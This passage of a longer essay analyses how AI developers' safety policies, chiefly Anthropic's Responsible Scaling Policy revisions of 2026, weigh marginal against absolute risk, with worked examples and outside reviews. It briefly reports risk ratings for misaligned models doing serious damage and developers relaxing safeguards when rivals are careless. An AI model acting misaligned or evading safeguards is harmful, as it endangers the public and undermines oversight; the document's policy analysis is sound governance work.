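A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute would impose strict liability for catastrophic harms "caused by frontier AI models". Victims wouldn't have to prove negligence or a defect, so A couldn't defend itself by showing it had guarded its model carefully. Victims would still have to prove causation, and A could still argue that C's decision to copy the model, or an attacker's decision to use the copy, was a new intervening act.

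## Marginal and absolute risk in developers' safety policies

Strict liability would make a developer pay after its system had caused a catastrophe, but the developer still largely decides whether to take the risk. Several companies have published policies on how they will make that decision. A typical policy lists the dangerous abilities the company will test for and the precautions it will take once a system has them. The company must also choose whether to judge its systems by the danger they pose or by the danger they add to what rivals' systems already pose. Developers call the added danger "marginal risk" and contrast it with "absolute risk", a term with several meanings.

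Anthropic's policy is the most useful to study here because the company partly switched from one approach to the other in February 2026.

### A limit with an exception

The earlier approach appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risks below acceptable levels. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached this threshold needed a specified standard of protection against misuse and theft. If Anthropic couldn't meet the standard immediately, it had to use an equally protective stopgap. Failing that, it had to withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete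 the weights.

Under a rule like this, Developer A would look only at its own system and would not subtract anything for B. But a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The reason given was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

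Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the old commitment as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That was the general rule, but the description omits a footnote that made an exception to it. The rewrite made that exception a central part of the policy.

### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic (2026) calls it a comprehensive rewrite. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, is the fourth revision of version 3.0.

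Anthropic explains the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. In the running example, total risk rises from 17% to 20% if A drops out.

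The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet its recommended industry standard for AI that could help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The gap between its plans and its recommendations is wider for AI that could automate research. Anthropic recommends that developers of such AI show that their models would not make any user or thief, even one backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It says that it cannot, acting alone, guarantee the safety of AI this advanced. Mowshowitz points out that in August Anthropic's protections for model weights still did not cover attacks by nation states.

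In place of the old limit, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and explain whether the benefits of its work justify the risks. A developer that follows such a policy can continue at any level of risk, as long as it gives its reasons.

### When rivals become part of the argument

Anthropic defines "marginal risk analysis" as an argument that its own systems look less dangerous once one allows for the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". This is close to the counterfactual difference, in which A takes B's presence as given. The argument depends largely on those other risks being unavoidable. A and B can each call the other's risk unavoidable, even though an agreement between them could reduce both.

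Anthropic has extra duties only if it relies on this argument and has also concluded that the absolute level of risk from systems like its own, across the industry, is high. In that case, its Risk Report must compare its models and precautions with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. The report must also describe the benefits of keeping Anthropic's existing models or building stronger ones, and what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

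Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that oversees parts of the policy. If marginal risk analysis plays a "major role" in a decision to proceed, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by an AI governance research organisation, describes this approval as necessary whenever a decision rests "partly" on marginal risk. In version 3.4, a partial role triggers only the four disclosures. Suppose Anthropic judged that industry-wide risk was high and gave five reasons for continuing, one of which was that rivals would carry on anyway. It would have to publish the comparison with its rivals, but it could argue that one reason in five was not a major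 role, in which case the trust would have no veto.

Anthropic also decides whether the risk is "high", and the policy gives no number for that threshold. Since April, the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, which gives it some means of checking Anthropic's judgment. Mowshowitz notes that the trust did not ask for a review in August and thinks it should next time.

### Promises that depend on competitors

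An appendix to Anthropic's safety policy sets out what the company will do in three situations that depend on its competitors. The contents page of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists such an appendix, so it has been part of the policy since that rewrite.

The first promise in Anthropic's current appendix applies if the company has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Until it can, it must delay its work for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can itself make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall precautions, and delay its work if necessary. The third applies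 if a competitor has a significantly better individual precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay anything.

These promises require delay only where waiting would not let a careless rival take the lead. If A held the only licence, the first promise would apply, since B could not overtake it. In the race, neither promise applies, because A is not clearly ahead and B is not careful. Yet this is the situation in which A would most want to use a marginal argument. A developer also has no duty to wait if it lacks clear evidence about its competitors. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, which leaves the decision to its own judgement.

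A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. According to Mowshowitz, the strongest model in the August report found the causes of 62.8% of a set of past technical problems at Anthropic, and the company thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score about 85%. Anthropic also judged that AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress. The promises to delay therefore probably did not yet apply. In November, ABC News reported that Anthropic's own pace had doubled. This does not settle whether the promises now apply, because the policy compares progress in AI capabilities with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.

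### Several meanings of "absolute"

In its February Risk Report, Anthropic defined marginal risk as the risk its systems impose "over and above the risks posed by other AI developers' systems". It defined absolute risk as the industry-wide level of risk if all developers had models and practices similar to its own.

Even the first definition can be read in two ways. With both developers in the race, the total risk is 17% and B's system poses 12%, so A's marginal risk is 5 percentage points, which is the proximate-cause probability. If A instead subtracts the 20% that B would pose alone, its marginal risk is −3 points. This is the counterfactual difference, and only this reading accounts for A keeping B out of first place.

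Anthropic's policy uses "absolute" differently. For each kind of threat, Anthropic promises to analyse the "remaining absolute risk", which it explains as the risk left after its own precautions. For Developer A, that is again 5%. But in the rule on marginal arguments, "absolute" refers to the risk that such systems impose "industry-wide", which suggests the actual total from all developers.

| Term | Meaning | Figure for A |
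|---|---|---|
| Marginal risk (Risk Report) | Risk beyond that from other developers' systems | 5% or −3 points |
| Absolute risk (policy, for each threat) | Risk left after the developer's precautions | 5% |
| Absolute risk (policy, rule on marginal arguments) | Risk from such systems across the industry | 17% |
| Absolute risk (Risk Report) | Risk if every developer were like this one | 10% |

Suppose A called any level above 15% "high". The actual total is 17%, so A would have to make the four disclosures before relying on a marginal argument. Under the Risk Report's definition, the figure would be only 10%, and A would not have to make any of them. A careful company in a careless industry would then be exempt from the disclosures because of its own care, even though they are required because of the danger around it.

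### If every developer did the same

The 10% comes from imagining that B had the same system and practices as A. Whichever developer came first, its system would fail in 10% of cases, so

total risk if both were like A = (0.5 × 10%) + (0.5 × 10%) = 10%.

If both were like B, the total would be 24%. These figures are a fourth measure, separate from the three main ones. They are based on the question "What if everyone did that?", which Glover discussed in connection with weapons research.

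| Percentage points | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual difference | −3 | +9 |
| Proximate-cause probability | 5 | 12 |
| Equal share | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Total risk if both were like this developer | 10 | 24 |

The fourth measure describes how dangerous a developer's way of working would be if every developer adopted it. It doesn't divide up the actual risk, so its two figures can add up to 34 points when the total risk is 17. A developer with only a 1% chance of coming first and a system that failed as often as A's would have a proximate-cause probability of 0.1%, but it would still score 10 on the fourth measure.

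The great advantage of this measure is that a developer can't lower its score by pointing to rivals. If there is a 10% probability that ten developers share a fatal flaw, each scores the full 10%, even though removing any one of them would leave the risk unchanged. Likewise, an arms seller wouldn't score lower because its competitors would deliver identical weapons.

This measure is a poor guide to action, though. If A slowed down while B kept hurrying, A's score would fall to 8, but total risk would rise to 19.2% because B would come first more often. The same problem arises with Glover's state that disarms alone. The measure also leaves out A's effect on its rivals' behaviour. If A's entry made B so hasty that B's failure rate reached 35%, A's score would still be 10.

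Anthropic's definition doesn't describe the imagined world in enough detail. If ten developers ran systems like A's, each with an independent 10% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the models were so similar that either all of them had the flaw or none did, the chance would be only 10%. "Similar models" could describe either case. The phrase also covers the models' abilities, not just the developers' precautions, so a leading developer has to imagine a world in which its weaker competitors have all caught up. That world could be more dangerous than the present one even if every competitor adopted the leader's precautions.

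### Ratings in 2026

Anthropic says that its reports assess both marginal and absolute risk, and Mowshowitz welcomes this. The summary ratings are words rather than numbers.

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned model doing serious damage | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| AI that automates research | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible | Low but not negligible |
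| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low but not negligible |

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview, came out between the two reports. In April it rated the risk from misalignment as still very low but higher than for earlier models. Axios reports that cybersecurity incidents led Anthropic to raise the rating to "low" in August. According to Mowshowitz, the company thought its formal argument probably still supported "very low". He considers that description misleading at best and is inclined to call the risk "medium".

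In August, Anthropic also revised its February rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from very low to low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these chats took place over eleven months. The mistaken rating matters for the rule on marginal arguments because a company that underrates its risk will also be late to notice that it owes the public an explanation.

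Anthropic does not seem to have used a marginal argument to justify any decision under the policy so far. In February, it based its case for continuing on the low rating for each threat and on the benefits of its position in the industry. In August, every rating was again low, so the condition that industry-wide risk be high was apparently not met. Anthropic still makes a less formal comparison with rivals, which Mowshowitz sums up as "You should see the other guy," when it claims that its presence in the industry has benefits.

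METR (2026), an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February section on automated research and concluded that it did not adequately support the rating of "very low". Its objections included weaknesses in the overall argument and in how Anthropic interpreted its results. A rating without adequate support is a weak basis for deciding that no further disclosure is due, even though METR did not show that the risk was high.

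Reviewers also depend on the company for access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expected the terms to be different in future.

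The ratings also cover only part of the total risk that Amodei put at 10–25%. They apply to existing models, and Anthropic's main categories leave out cyberattacks, which Mowshowitz finds odd. So a "low" rating in August is compatible with a large risk over the coming decade.

Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic estimated the chances that a given group would try to develop a new biological weapon, that the attempt would succeed and that the weapon would then be used. It treated a 1 in 50 chance of catastrophe per decade as near the top of the range and mentioned figures as low as 1 in 20,000, a 400-fold difference. If a regulator set a limit of 1.5% per decade, the high estimate would exceed it and the low one would fall far below it. One developer's addition to that threat would be even harder to estimate.

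### Marginal tests at OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had a clause much like Anthropic's old footnote. It allowed OpenAI to reduce its own requirements for a kind of risk if another developer released a high-risk system of that kind without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It also had to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

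The condition on overall risk is hard to meet because a developer that relaxes its safeguards can raise that risk even if it remains more careful than its rival. Suppose 100 attackers can each try both companies' systems, and that OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of them and the rival's stop 40%. If the two sets of safeguards work independently, both stop 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of attackers, so 64 succeed. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards until they stopped only 45%, still more than the rival's 40%, both would stop 0.45 × 0.4 = 18% of attackers, and 82 would succeed, 18 more than before.

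The result is different if attackers differ only in skill. Suppose that anyone who could beat OpenAI's relaxed safeguards could also beat the rival's. Then 60 attackers succeed whether or not OpenAI relaxes its safeguards. As with shared and independent flaws, the marginal risk depends on how much the two companies' failures overlap. Before using the clause, OpenAI would need evidence about that overlap as well as evidence that its rival was careless.

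The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the rival limits a race to the bottom. If two companies both followed it, neither could let its safeguards fall below the other's. But a third company without such a rule could still lead both to weaken their safeguards to a level just above its own.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, set a comparative threshold for stopping development. Meta said it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios if it could not reduce the risk enough. Models that gave significant help without making a scenario possible fell into a lower category, and Meta would not release them until it had reduced the risk.

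If "uniquely" is read literally, a developer can avoid the strictest category by being the second to build a dangerous system. If B's system already enables an attack, A's equally dangerous system doesn't uniquely enable it, just as neither of Parfit's two shooters makes a difference alone. Only the first developer to reach a dangerous ability would have to stop, so a single reckless company that didn't stop could lift the restriction for everyone.

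### Models that nobody can withdraw

The comparison has a better justification in research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues objected to studies that reported what a model could help an attacker do without comparing it with what the attacker could already do using a search engine or other existing tools. They proposed that researchers first specify a threat and describe the existing risk and defences, then look for evidence of marginal risk, consider how easily society could defend against it, and state their assumptions. Most of the misuse studies they examined did not do enough to establish the marginal risk.

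This framework corrects an overestimate of risk. If a model repeats instructions from a library book, attributing all the danger of those instructions to the model overstates the effect of releasing it. But the framework only estimates that effect, and does not establish how large an effect is acceptable.

OpenAI used a comparison of this kind in August 2025, before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models. Its researchers trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. To judge its absolute risk, they compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that had not reached the company's threshold for high risk, and it performed worse. They also judged its marginal risk by comparing it with existing open-weight models, and found that it might have added slightly to biological capabilities but did not substantially advance them. OpenAI said that these results contributed to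 its decision to release the models.

Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't recall the copies. The next developer to make the comparison can therefore treat that model as a permanent part of the existing risk.

### Five releases of one point each

The main objection to marginal limits is that the existing risk keeps growing. Suppose total risk starts at 10% and each new release may add no more than 1.5 percentage points. Five releases that each add 1 point would all stay within the limit, but together they would raise total risk to 15%.

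| Release | Total risk before | Total risk after | Rise over existing systems | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 11% | 1 point | 1 point |
| Second | 11% | 12% | 1 point | 2 points |
| Third | 12% | 13% | 1 point | 3 points |
| Fourth | 13% | 14% | 1 point | 4 points |
| Fifth | 14% | 15% | 1 point | 5 points |

All five releases pass, yet together they have raised total risk by 5 points, more than three times the limit. A single system that added 5 points would have failed. Lowering the limit would not solve the problem, because developers could release smaller improvements more often.

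A test based on how much a model helps an attacker can have the same problem. Mowshowitz mentions a study of 2025 models in which AI made people 1.42 times as effective at a task. If each of five successive models made attackers 1.42 times as effective as the previous model did, the last would make them 1.42⁵, or about 5.8, times as effective as they were at the start, even though no single release had doubled their effectiveness.

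One remedy is to compare every release with the same starting point. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic decided whether a model had passed the first weapons threshold by comparing what attackers could achieve using the model with what they could have achieved using the online resources of 2023. A footnote explained that the company wanted to know how much risk the current generations of models were creating. Version 3.4 keeps a similar baseline for new chemical and biological weapons: a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023.

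Version 2.2 was inconsistent about this. Its test of safeguards was whether attackers could get information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe "relative to other available tools". If those tools include rivals' latest models, the baseline changes as rivals release new ones.

With a fixed baseline, the second release in the table would fail, because total risk would have risen 2 points since the start. If B made the first release and A the second, A might reasonably complain that B had used up most of the allowance, and that A had to stop even though it added no more risk than B did.

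Giving each developer its own allowance avoids this complaint. If A made three of the releases and B made two, they would have added 3 and 2 points, so each would have exceeded a 1.5-point limit on its combined releases. But if five developers made one release each, each would stay within the limit and total risk would still rise by 5 points. Only a limit on total risk prevents both kinds of growth, and it requires someone with authority over all the developers.

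Choosing a baseline can be difficult even for one company. In July, Anthropic considered a case in which AI tools greatly speed up AI research but other things slow it down, so that overall progress is no faster than before. Suppose progress used to run at 12 units a year and still does, but would have fallen to 6 without AI tools. The tools have doubled the pace compared with a world without them. Anthropic decided that this would not cross its threshold, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration, and steady progress might simply continue. Comparing progress with its past pace is sensible for an alarm, but it would be the wrong way to measure how much difference AI makes.

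### Disclosure in place of a limit

Anthropic addresses the problem in the example of five releases by combining its marginal limit with a promise to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' systems. GovAI sees this as a way for Anthropic to signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high even when it decides to proceed. At the fifth release, a developer that kept this promise would have to report the total risk of 15%, not only the 1 percentage point it added.

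However, reporting total risk doesn't reduce it. If a careless competitor is close behind, Version 3.4 sets no level of total risk above which Anthropic must stop. The company could make all four disclosures, get approval from the board and the trust, and release a sixth system.

A defender of the rewrite can reply that one company's limit would not have done much better. If A had made only one of the five releases, refusing to make it would have kept the total at 14% at best, and at 15% if B made a similar release instead. The old policy was also never an unconditional promise, because it allowed an exception for this situation. Both points are fair, but A would still have contributed to the risk. They also depend on a prediction about B that A has an interest in making. A firm promise to stop, by contrast, would have given B some evidence that A could be trusted in an agreement.

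In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He thinks the most important parts are the disclosures and the points at which senior people can block a decision, and that the whole arrangement depends on trust in Anthropic.

By August, Mowshowitz was no more inclined to rely on the wording. He writes that he takes such documents seriously but no longer literally. He expects a company to change a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act on a plainly dangerous model even if it crosses no threshold. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions about what to release. But he would prefer them to honour a threshold even when it seems not to matter, because a commitment made in advance is meant to hold when people under pressure find reasons to break it.

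The policy's history gives him some support. Anthropic clarified its threshold for automated research in April, revised the one for new chemical and biological weapons in May, and revised the research threshold again in July. Such changes can correct real mistakes, and Anthropic records each one publicly. But a company can change its thresholds as well as the baseline, so an outsider comparing two Risk Reports has to check whether both use the same threshold.

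Anthropic says the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. These third parties would decide which companies have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. They could set a limit on total risk and divide it among the developers, but they would need a rule for deciding how much of the risk belongs to each.
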